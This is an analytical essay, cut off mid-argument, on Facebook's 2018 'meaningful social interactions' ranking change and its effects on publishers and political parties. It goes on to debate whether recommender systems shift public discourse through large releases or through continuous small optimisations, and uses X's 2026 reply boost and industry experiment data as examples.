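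The reports about comments may not conflict. If comments fell by 10% among users on the old ranking and by 6% among users on the new one, the test would show an increase even though both groups commented less. The difference over time spent is harder to explain. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, and Metz reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be true if people cut back on other parts of Facebook, or if the company changed the ranking between the two measurements, but neither article resolves the difference.

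In April 2018, however, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. They could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September Facebook was using this mixture in 11 countries, so within nine months it no longer had a single worldwide ranking objective. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits, and that ranking public content better would do more.

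Users were less pleased than one would infer from the activity figures. Facebook's data scientists surveyed them repeatedly over the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. One memo found that people considered content from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, as Facebook had expected from the original research. But according to the documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, the effects of emphasizing reshares and comments outweighed this gain.

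The published accounts do not give the size of the fall in satisfaction or compare it with a holdout group, though Facebook evidently had one. Cameron and colleagues list an internal paper on surveying a "2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", from an experiment Facebook ran after adjusting MSI in mid-2018.

### Publishers and the Peretti email

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisiveness. His example, a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments were long enough to count as significant, the ranking gave them the same weight as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care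 were reaching few people.

Peretti added that junk science, very disturbing news and gross images were also doing well, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He was writing about nine months after the release, based on BuzzFeed's own numbers and what he had seen of other publishers. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, so he had an obvious commercial interest, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously enough to cite it in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

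Another memo, from November 2018, tested part of his claim. Its author found that when a post linking to BuzzFeed attracted more negative comments, more people clicked on the link, and found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers. The author predicted that some publishers would choose the more profitable approach even if it harmed their readers. This is good evidence that negativity was rewarded with clicks in late 2018, but the author did not compare the result with 2017, so it does not show that the January change created the reward. Alarming stories could attract both clicks and angry comments under almost any ranking.

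Traffic fell, at least at the publishers for which the Journal gave figures. The Journal compared Comscore's estimates for the first half of 2018 with those for the previous six months.

| Site | Change in traffic |
|---|---|
| ABC News | −12% |
| BuzzFeed | −13% |
| Breitbart | −46% |
| Topix | −53% |

Chris Tolles, the former chief executive of the local news site Topix, said that Facebook had been its main source of visitors, so the ranking change is a likely cause of its losses. The figures are weaker evidence for the other sites because they cover all traffic, not just visits from Facebook, and news sites can lose readers for many reasons. Four sites are too few to represent the industry. The six-month averages do not show whether the losses came at once in January or built up by June.

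### The party that went from half to 80% negative

In the most quoted finding, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the change in the algorithm. Two Facebook researchers reported this in April 2019 after a trip to the European Union, where they met people who ran parties' social media accounts.

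The report did not name the party, and no one outside it seems to have checked the count. Parties also have reasons to blame Facebook for their own tone. But the team was admitting to something unflattering, and other parties gave similar accounts. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. Facebook heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties claimed to have changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

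The Washington Post later asked Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, to analyze the parties' public posts. His results, in a report that Stars and Stripes reprinted, only partly support this account. Negative posts were more likely to get large numbers of shares after 2018, whereas earlier a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018.

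Batorski looked only at official pages and pointed out that much of the parties' fighting happens on pages with no formal link to them. A party could keep its own page polite and leave the attacks to others. The unnamed party may also have been one of the smaller ones. Still, the two largest parties do not show the pattern that the 80% figure suggests, and one of them began changing its tone three years before the release.

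The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months. That period began in autumn 2017, with the clashes over Catalan independence, and also included the ranking change, so here too it is hard to separate the effects of the national crisis from those of the new ranking.

### How far to trust the documents

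Haugen's papers are a selection of Facebook's internal documents, and journalists selected from those. Lawyers removed most employees' names before the papers reached the press, which makes it hard to tell a senior analyst's finding from a passing remark. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former Facebook integrity employee who worked on harmful content complained about this. Much of the material came from Workplace, the company's internal version of Facebook, where anyone could comment on anything. The former employee thought reporters often treated casual posts by people with no part in a decision as internal debate.

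This criticism applies to some of the papers more than others. The note setting out survey methods and a table of weights is a record of work done, and Facebook has disputed its significance more than its contents. An employee's comment that Facebook had polarised their mother is an anecdote. The report on the European parties falls between the two because it is a careful account of what other people claimed. Some relevant documents remain unpublished. Cameron and colleagues released an internal series explaining the MSI metric but left out two parts because they contained sensitive information.

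### Cutting the angry reaction to zero

Before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether giving reactions five times the weight of a like would favour controversial posts. The employee pointed out that a story about buying a coffee might earn a few likes from friends, while "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would draw angry reactions and so spread further. Colleagues agreed this was possible, and one replied that the company was already working against engagement bait.

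Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages over about three years:

| Date | "Angry", in likes | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to launch | 5 | all 5 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | all 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | all 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "love" and "care" 2, "wow" and "haha" 1 |

The reports disagree about the last value for "sad", which Canal Meio gives as 1 and Merrill and Oremus give as 2.

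Evidence for a cut had been building since April 2019, when an employee wrote that political figures had weaponized the angry reaction. That November, a study found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content than on other posts about politics and health. Staff proposed different weights for different emotions, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. One employee later explained that Facebook had not wanted to judge the value of different feelings. Appearances also influenced the final decision. A July 2020 document shows that staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

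After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. The published reports do not give the size of these effects. In the same set of September changes, Facebook also adjusted other weights and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain all of the effects.

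Angry reactions were also a small part of the total. A 2020 document counted 429 million of them a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At five points each, the angry reactions would have supplied about 2.1 billion points, under 2% of the combined total for the three. Their influence was concentrated on political and health posts, where they were far more common, but comments still counted there. If all 15 reactions in the earlier example were angry, cutting their weight to zero would lower that post's score from 395 to 320, still well ahead of the 200 likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post's account as misleading about the weights, and "love" did earn as much as "angry" until September 2020.

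Facebook also tried to push harmful posts down without changing the points, but this often failed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion, while the average post scored a few hundred. The usual penalty only halved a harmful post's score, so those with the highest scores stayed at the top of the feed.

### Removing downstream MSI

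In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Staff later concentrated on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing it for political ("civic") and health content also reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. In her account of the meeting, he was open to a test but "doesn't think we could go broad", and the company would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI. This condition was hard to meet, because removing a term that exists to raise MSI will usually lower it. Facebook had adopted MSI to stand for users' well-being, and was now using it to decide whether to correct a harm that optimizing for MSI had helped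 cause.

The fix applied only to civic and health posts, so it relied on software to recognise them. The software missed a large share of civic posts in many of the countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal announcement, proposed a month-long test of removing the downstream term from all content in most of those countries, alongside two other limits on reshares. The test covered 4% of users, a quarter of whom formed the control group. The announcement does not include results.

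In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. The company's own data scientists had been making a similar point since 2018, though user surveys and criticism after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 also pushed Facebook to show less politics.

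### Facebook's defence

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders. A spokesperson told Fox Business that the goal of MSI, as its name suggested, was to favour posts that start conversations between family and friends (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Spokespeople also said that the company kept refining the formula, and they denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions.

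Facebook's internal memo *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, from autumn 2021, repeated that research on well-being had largely driven the change. It also conceded that users had become more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views, but treated this as a normal part of having relatives and classmates.

The research was real, and the survey of 69,000 people suggests that staff made some effort to find out what users valued. But the memos show that falling engagement was also a motive, and defending the purpose of the change does not answer Peretti's complaint about its result. He had written that MSI ranking did not reward the meaningful interactions it was named after, not that Facebook wanted outrage. Backstrom came closer to answering him when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to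 catch them.

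## The case that large releases push society in steps

Frances Haugen, who leaked the Facebook documents, told 60 Minutes that the root of Facebook's problem was the 2018 change to its ranking, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower*. According to an internal report from April 2019 that she copied, European parties "feel strongly that the change to the algorithm has forced them to skew negative". BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti also blamed the 2018 change, and some researchers agree. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) called the change's effect on the political share of posts from the pages and groups people followed "immediate, massive, and sustained".

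No single source makes the whole argument, but the sources' claims fit together. On this view, small adjustments to a ranking formula have little effect outside the company. A large release changes the incentives of millions of people on the same day, and public debate soon moves to a new level and stays there.

### One rule for everyone

When many people change their behaviour independently, most of the changes cancel out. Suppose 10,000 page editors each raise or lower their share of negative posts for their own reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average will typically move by only 10/√10,000, or 0.1 points. If a new ranking rule also pushes every editor one point towards negative posts, the average moves by about one point, ten times its usual movement, though no editor would notice such a small push. Facebook had 2.8 billion users when Haugen spoke, so its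 ranking rule influenced an unusually large number of people at once.

People also influence each other, which can enlarge the effect. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite a voting experiment on Facebook in the United States. The platform let users announce that they had voted and showed them how many others had. This produced 60,000 additional votes among the users themselves and another 280,000 through their friends, so a study of direct effects alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the total. The experiment tested a message, not a ranking change. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point out that feedback between people can shrink or reverse an effect.

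Averaging explains why the effects of a common rule add up, but not why they should arrive suddenly. If Facebook raised a weight slightly every week, everyone would still be subject to the same rule, but the effects would build up gradually. The step view therefore also depends on most of the pressure coming from a few large changes. Haugen's evidence on this is mixed. In *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, 2021), a transcript of her testimony to the British Parliament, she described a company that runs many experiments almost continuously and accepts "tiny additions of harm" in return for growth.

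### Producers learn of the change together

A small change in reach is hard for a producer to see. Suppose the reach of a page's posts varies so much that its standard deviation equals its mean, and the page publishes four posts a day. The average over n posts then has a standard error of 1/√n of the mean. A fall of size d, as a fraction of the old reach, stands out at two standard errors once

n = (2/d)²

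If reach halves, the editor needs 16 posts, or four days, to be fairly sure of it. If reach falls by 5%, she needs 1,600 posts, or 400 days, and the platform will probably have changed its formula again by then.

A producer may not need statistics to notice a ranking change when it comes in a large public release. Facebook warned Pages in January 2018 that some would lose reach, and traffic at several publishers fell that year. Competing producers got the news at about the same time, and each had reason to worry that the others would adapt first. Nina Jankowicz, a researcher on Central and Eastern Europe at the Wilson Center in Washington, told Hagey and Horwitz that parties there now had an incentive to write posts that collect comments and shares, often by tapping into anger. In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist wrote that publishers and political operatives "rely more on negativity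 and sensationalism for distribution" because of the recent changes.

However, Facebook announced that it would reward conversation between friends, without saying that angry comments would be rewarded too. Producers had to learn that from their own results. In CBS News' *Highlights from 60 Minutes' interview with the Facebook whistleblower*, Haugen describes publishers as "realizing" that divisive content gets more views, which sounds more like learning than reacting to an announcement. More than a dozen publishing executives also told Hagey and Horwitz that the 2018 change was the final straw after several years of constantly changing policies. Their trust in Facebook had been declining for some time, even if the last loss was sudden.

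### A new way to score

Producers earn points only for what the ranking formula measures, so adding a new measure can make a whole style of post worth producing for the first time. Small adjustments to the existing weights change the order of posts that were nearly tied.

Suppose a page can post either rescued dogs or attacks on a rival politician. A viewer has a 10% chance of liking the dogs and a 0.2% chance of writing a long comment about them. For the attack, the chances are 4% and 1%. A like is worth 1 point and a long comment c points, so the dogs score 0.10 + 0.002c and the attack scores 0.04 + 0.01c. (The probabilities are invented.)

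| Points for a long comment (c) | Dogs | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| 5.5 | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| 30 | 0.160 | 0.340 |

Raising c from 5 to 5.5 gives the page no reason to change what it posts, but raising it to 30, the value Facebook gave a significant comment in 2018, makes the attack post worth more than twice as much as the dog post.

Some of this effect can occur before producers change what they post. Haugen told the British committee that a Facebook group with half a million members might produce 500 or 1,000 posts a day, of which only three get delivered. With so many posts to choose from, a new formula can select quarrels that already exist. People then look for weaknesses in the formula, a practice she called "virality hacking". She thought this favoured bad actors, because good publishers were already publishing everything they could.

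The two styles of post score the same at c = 7.5. If Facebook had raised c by half a point a month from 5, the attack post would have overtaken the dog post after five months, so gradual tuning can produce the same switch. Whether MSI was a new measure is also debatable, since Facebook already counted comments and shares. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time fits the argument better, because watch time had not been the leading signal there before.

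A recent experiment suggests that a platform can cause a lasting shift without changing its ranking objective. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted particular content to some of its users. The promotion raised late-night engagement by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. They attribute this to the recommender learning from the promotion that demand for the content was strong, which ordinary use would not have revealed, and updating what it showed. The result supports the idea of lasting jumps, but not the idea that they come mainly from large changes of objective.

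### Why a small test misses producers

The remaining argument is about what a platform can learn before it launches a change. An ordinary A/B test assumes that one person's result does not depend on which group other people are in (the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA). This assumption is usually false on a platform where some users make what others watch.

Suppose that under the old ranking a friendly post gets 100 views per thousand followers and a quarrelsome one gets 80. Under the new ranking they get 60 and 140. If the platform gives the new ranking to a fraction f of users, the producer's followers are a mixture of the two groups, so

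friendly post = 100 − 40f

quarrelsome post = 80 + 60f

| Share of users on the new ranking | Friendly post | Quarrelsome post |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 80 |
| 3% | 98.8 | 81.8 |
| 20% | 92 | 92 |
| 100% | 60 | 140 |

During a 3% test the friendly post still does better, so the producer has no reason to change until the rollout passes 20%. The test will correctly show that users on the new ranking see more of the existing quarrels, but it will not show the extra quarrels that producers write after the full release.

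Even a producer who changes early will barely affect the comparison, because the two groups of users share the same creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports this for a video platform where creators upload more than four million videos a day.

Dividing the creators instead causes a different error, which *The Price of Isolation* (2026) describes. Creators in both groups compete for the same viewers, so the treated group's gain is partly the control group's loss. If a platform boosts half its creators and their views rise from 500 to 600 while the other half's fall from 500 to 400, the test shows a 50% advantage, but the gain would disappear if every creator got the boost and people watched no more than before. The test is also technically difficult because two different models have to rank the two groups' posts and the platform must then merge the results into one feed for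 each viewer, as *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) points out.

Platforms can work around this. For *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024), researchers paired 3% of creators with 3% of users in each of two groups for three weeks. Users saw only posts by creators in their own group, and no one else saw those posts, so each creator's whole audience was on one system. But isolating groups changes the feed by itself, because it shrinks the pool of creators and viewers. *The Price of Isolation* found differences from isolation even with no treatment, and on measures of how new content fares they were about as large as typical treatment effects.

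LinkedIn has tried a more local version, which applies the new ranking to the people around one user so that this user experiences something close to a full release. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) compared two algorithms using about 180,000 such central users. Both algorithms recommended posts that were equally likely to be reshared, but the posts drew different amounts of engagement after a reshare, much like the distinction behind Facebook's downstream MSI. An ordinary test had found little difference in how the surrounding people behaved. The central users still took 7% more viral actions, though with a p-value of 0.1 this is only suggestive. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) used the same kind of local test and found 5.26% more retained creators after engineers added a term for creators' benefit to the ranking formula.

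The argument is therefore right about ordinary tests, such as those Facebook ran on MSI before its launch, which give a publisher or a party almost no incentive to change its posts. But the claim that producers' responses appear only at full release is too strong, because a platform can detect some of them earlier with a specially designed test. The argument also shows when the incentive arrives but not how fast producers act on it. If they take a year, content changes gradually even though the release has a precise date.

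### X's boost for friends' posts

A change X made in July 2026 looks like a clear example of a sudden effect. Many people use X's replies to argue, so a system that favours posts likely to draw replies can favour "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding.

On 13 July Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" that would show people's posts more often to those who follow them back. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports his reason, which was that friends appeared too rarely in the replies and this made them feel like a "battleground". On 18 August, after leaving that job, he made a much larger claim in response to press coverage of a study of X's feed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*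 (2026) quotes him as writing that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that giving it a "15x boost" on friends' posts had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

The mechanism is plausible. Suppose a stranger's provocative post has a 4% chance of drawing a reply and a friend's ordinary post has a 1.5% chance. If only replies count and each is worth 5 points, the posts score 0.20 and 0.075. If the value of a reply to a friend then rises to 20 points, the friend's post scores 0.30 and moves ahead. The stranger's post still scores 0.20, so the change should help only users whose friends post often enough to fill the feed.

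However, the bonus in the published code raises a reply from 5 points to 20, which is a fourfold boost, not a fifteenfold one. Bier may have been describing the 15 points that X adds, or X may have changed the weight before it published the code.

No one outside X seems to have checked the effect on ragebait, and Bier did not explain how the company measured it. The study he was answering used data from September and October 2024, so it cannot test the effect. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the reporter wrote that his own feed suggested otherwise, but he was describing only one feed.

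X has also kept working on the problem. In a later release, Mick found labels for posts that push people to reply, and a note from X that the ranking does not count predicted replies for such posts. He could not confirm that this was live. He also found a 70% cut, currently switched off, for strangers' posts with unusually many reposts per like, which X calls "negativity". If ragebait had really fallen by nine-tenths, such measures would be less urgent, though not pointless.

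If Bier's claim is true, what people saw changed in a large step within about a month. But the step came from reweighting an existing prediction, which weakens the argument that large effects need a new measure. The claim is also only about feeds, not about whether people on X started writing fewer angry posts.

### What the view must show

If large releases push society in steps, weekly or daily data should show feeds, and then producers' output, breaking from their earlier trends within weeks of a release and not before it. Zaman and colleagues report the effect only over periods of a year or more, so their results cannot settle this, although they call the effect "immediate".

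The same break should not appear where the release did not happen. Facebook offers a possible comparison, since by September 2018 it was using a weaker version of MSI in 11 countries. If MSI caused a jump in hostile posts, some of that increase should have faded there after the switch, unless producers kept the habits they had learned. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that this is quite possible, just as stopping a language course for a week would not undo years of learning. If hostile posts did not decline, that would therefore be weak evidence against the view, and the case for it has to depend mostly on the first jump.

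The step view also requires large releases to account for most of the change. Suppose the share of negative posts on a platform rises by 30 points in three years, with three large releases in that time. The four weeks after each release make up 12 of the 156 weeks, so a steady rise would put about 2.3 points in them. If 20 points of the rise came in those weeks, the step view is right about that platform. If only 4 points did, the share rose slightly faster after releases, but most of the change happened at other times.

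Finally, the steps must reach beyond the feed. Outsiders could test this on X. If the July boost took most of the audience away from ragebait, people who post it for attention should have noticed within weeks, and the number of such posts should have dropped in August or September 2026. That drop would be much better evidence than Bier's figure, because it would show people changing what they post in response to a release with a known date.

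## The case that the pressure builds continuously

Outsiders can date MSI and X's boost for friends' posts because these changes were announced. On the opposing view, such releases are a small and unrepresentative part of how ranking changes. Platforms alter their recommenders every day, nearly always to keep people coming back, and the changes add up. A famous release only marks a day when the company explained some of them. Most of the evidence comes from engineers who were describing their own systems and had no stake in this debate.

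### The number of launches

Instagram uses more than 1,000 machine-learning models, which rank comments, notifications and suggested tags as well as the feed. According to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), new software raised the number of model launches from "a few" a week to more than ten, or over 500 a year. Lees and Martin Montull (2025), two production engineers at Meta, report that thousands of experiments run at the same time in advertising. Google's search engine is not a feed, but Google's figures for it show the scale. In 2023 Google ran over 700,000 search experiments and made 4,781 launches, about 13 a day.

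The models also keep learning between launches. In 2021 and 2022, updates based on recent behaviour typically took three to six hours to reach Meta's recommendation models. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) describes how engineers cut this delay to 10–30 minutes and then, from 2024, to about one minute. If a new quarrel starts drawing comments, the models can adjust to it within minutes.

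Staged releases are weaker evidence that the pressure builds gradually. Instagram's engineers used to move traffic to a new model in blocks of about 20%, and automation has cut launch times from days to hours. A change spread over a few hours is still abrupt. Facebook's rollout of MSI took months, so it is better evidence of a gradual increase.

Agents built on large language models have begun to raise the pace further. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that write, train and test changes to the ranking model. They run about 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten by engineers working by hand, and the language model cost about $20,000 over six months. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, three such agent systems turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for full release in three weeks, according to *AgentX* (2026).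 A follow-up, *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), reports that agents completed 636 model experiments in about 25 days. Of these, 560 beat the existing model on past data, but the follow-up documents only five launch reviews.

Kuaishou's bottleneck was live traffic. In the three-week trial, reviewers and automatic checks rejected 268 ideas, 65% of them because another experiment or a holdout group was already using the same setting. *AutoRSE* (2026), a benchmark of agents on six recommendation tasks, found that agents improve performance mostly through engineering refinements and rarely change the core algorithm. If that continues, automation will bring many more small launches but few additional changes on the scale of MSI.

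### Adding up small gains

Most launches gain very little. Wang and colleagues list nine that their agents produced for two parts of YouTube. These changed an unnamed YouTube-wide measure by between −0.02% and +0.08%, with an average of about 0.03%. On average, the agents' launches beat 64% of those that engineers had made by hand over six months, so the typical handmade launch probably gained even less.

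Suppose a platform makes 300 launches a year and each raises the time people spend there by 0.1%. If every gain lasts, time spent grows by a factor of 1.001³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.35, or 35%. It rises by about 0.6% in an average week, which nobody outside the company could tell apart from the effect of bad weather or a football tournament. These figures are illustrative, and the total depends heavily on the size of the lasting gain:

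| Lasting gain per launch | 100 launches | 300 launches | 520 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 68% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.03% | 3% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The last column shows a year of launches at Instagram's pace of ten a week. Kuaishou's eight launches in its main feed added 0.561% to time in the app, about 0.07% each, and a year at that rate would add about 10%.

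Real gains from different changes overlap, which is why companies keep holdout groups. If a better notification and a better video would each bring the same person back on Tuesday, both tests record an extra visit, but the platform gains only one. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) points out that when experiments share traffic, their separate estimates may not match the effect of any combination of changes the company could launch.

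Luck also inflates the total. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes that have no effect, each with a standard error of 0.05%, and launches those that appear to gain at least 0.1%. About 23 will pass by chance, with an average measured gain of 0.12%. These gains add up to 2.7%, though the true total is zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that it can severely bias estimates of cumulative returns. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) attributes the problem to using the same experiments to choose launches and to estimate their effects.

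Experiments that switch ranking off give a rough check on the sum. Cunningham and colleagues report that users given a roughly chronological feed for three months in 2020 spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The 20% fall implies that ranking had been raising time spent on Facebook by 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25), far more than any of the launches above achieved. These experiments don't show when the gain occurred, though, and the original switch from chronological to ranked order may have supplied most of it at once.

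A single release can take months to have its full effect on people's habits. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that the effect of a social media ranking change on the number of daily users has a half-life of about a month, meaning that half of the eventual effect arrives in that time. If the remainder keeps halving every month, a two-week test catches only about 28% of the effect, and 88% has arrived after three months. At ten launches a week, more than 40 such effects begin every month, and their sum changes smoothly even though each launch happens on a single date.

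Some launches are much larger. One of the nine YouTube launches raised the measure for its part of the site by 1.10%. Meta (2026) credits an advertising model comparable in size to large language models with 3% more conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for) and 5% more clicks among targeted users since its launch on Instagram in late 2025. A 3% gain equals about 30 launches of 0.1% each. Meta's gains were in advertising, not the feed, but if a few such models arrive each year, the pressure builds with visible jumps.

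### One goal behind many objectives

Small gains produce steady pressure only if they push in the same direction. Defenders of the continuous view can argue that they do, because the company judges every gain by whether people return every day. On this account, a platform adopts a new objective when the old one stops serving that goal, so each new objective is a correction within one long optimisation.

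The two best-known changes fit this account fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's later report that YouTube's move to watch time reduced clicks in the short run but increased retention (how reliably users come back) in the long run. Facebook likewise adopted MSI when staff feared that users would leave, and weakened it in India once daily use fell there.

Research on retention also supports this view. Participants in a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues generally found that high-effort actions best predict long-term retention. For example, a longer comment predicts it better than a shorter one, a repost with text better than one without, and a reaction better than a like. MSI's points follow the same order, so they can be read as an estimate of what keeps people coming back. This evidence is not fully independent, because the workshop drew on public documents about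 Facebook.

Even changes that seem to sacrifice engagement can increase it over time. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group.

Wang and colleagues write this arrangement down as a formula with two levels:

best configuration = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ))

Φ (phi) is everything the engineers may change, including the reward, which the ranking model learns to maximise. θ*(Φ) (theta) is the model trained on that reward, and M stands for the company's long-term measures. Engineers and agents may rewrite the reward as often as they like, but M stays the same. In one launch, the agents multiplied the old reward by a new signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The result is a new goal measure by any reasonable definition, but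 this was one of nine launches and raised the YouTube-wide measure by 0.05%.

To raise watch time, Kuaishou's agents similarly added a signal for what people do after a video, such as sharing, saving or replaying it. *AgentX* cautions that bait can trigger the same actions. Routine work can therefore add new proxies to a ranking formula, along with new ways to game them.

However, the top-level goal has been less constant than the argument requires. YouTube's company-wide target from late 2012 to 2016 was a billion hours watched a day, and Facebook judged its product managers by meaningful social interactions (MSI). A watch-time target differs from a daily-user target because someone who opens an app for five minutes every day counts as a full daily user but adds very little watch time.

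### Social trends without a release date

Steady improvement can also change behaviour that no launch was meant to affect. Cameron and colleagues published a presentation from May 2018 in which a Facebook employee argued that better ranking reduces the drawbacks of "bad" friendships. According to the employee, users rarely see posts from people with whom they share no interests, so they accept more friends and share less that is personal, and bad content spreads farther through the added connections. Other employees disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, the effect grew with each improvement in ranking.

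The visibility of news on Facebook also fell gradually from 2021. In November 2025, a US federal court in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* described a social media landscape that had "changed markedly" in only five years, but the judge was defining a market, not measuring the effects of ranking.

The most useful evidence comes from just before MSI. Pew Research Center's *‘Anger’ topped ‘love’ when Facebook users reacted to lawmakers’ posts* (2018) shows that angry reactions to posts by members of Congress overtook "love" after the 2016 election, about a year before the release. Pew counted reactions from 24 February 2016, when Facebook introduced them, to election day, and over an equally long period afterwards:

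| Reaction | Before the election (millions) | After (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 3.6 | nearly 14 |
| Love | 7 | about 12 |
| Sad | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Like | 111 | 129 |

*After 2016 election, angry reactions overtook love reactions from the Facebook audience* (Pew Research Center, 2018) reports that angry reactions rose from 2% of all reactions to the lawmakers' posts before the election to 6% between the election and the end of 2017. The share was still rising in December 2017, when it was 11%. Pew calls the growth in the number of angry reactions a 385% increase, but its counts imply that the number nearly quadrupled, to about 385% of the earlier figure. Pew also found that comments on the lawmakers' posts increased in the last months of 2017, although comments across Facebook were falling that year.

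Engagement with politicians' posts had also started to fall before MSI. In May 2018, some politicians were blaming the new ranking for hiding their posts. Nicholson (2018), writing for the analytics firm NewsWhip, checked their average engagement per post in *Are politicians being censored on Facebook?* Between May 2017 and April 2018, it fell to roughly a quarter of its earlier level for Bernie Sanders and to an eighth or a ninth for Elizabeth Warren, and the decline had begun long before January. His data start six months after an election, so some of the fall may reflect fading interest in politics.

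These trends count against the claim that MSI started the anger, but they are poor evidence that gradual ranking changes did. A platform-wide change in ranking should have affected both parties. Axios' *Democrats are angrier than Republicans on Facebook* (2018), summarising Pew's work, reports that the angry share of reactions more than tripled on Democrats' posts after the election but stayed at around 10% on Republicans'. The simplest explanation is that Democratic voters were angry about Donald Trump. Pew also found that angry reactions made up 13% of reactions to posts that attacked an opponent and 3% of reactions to other posts, so a party that goes into opposition will collect more of them under any ranking. People were also still getting used to the angry button, which was new.

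If Merrill and Oremus are right that Facebook began counting each reaction as five likes in 2017, some of that year's rise could be a response to that release. A rise before January 2018 also does not rule out a jump afterwards. Pew's data end in December 2017, so they cannot show whether the rise became steeper.

### A constant goal with changing weights

Suppose the continuous view is right that daily return has always been the real goal. Producers still respond to the weights, because the weights decide who sees their posts. Say a page can end a post with a provocative question, which raises the chance of a long comment from 0.2% to 0.5% and leaves the chance of a like at 10%. If both actions are worth one point, the question raises the post's score from 0.102 to 0.105, or 3%. If a release raises the comment to 30 points, the same question raises the score from 0.16 to 0.25, or 56%. The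 company's goal is the same on both days, but the reward for provocation has become thirty times as large in points. (The probabilities are invented, and Facebook has not published what a long comment was worth before MSI.)

One could reply that a company would never launch such a change unless it helped the goal, so the goal keeps the weights in check. But many different sets of weights may serve the goal almost equally well. Imagine that daily users, as a percentage of the best possible number, depend on the comment weight w like this:

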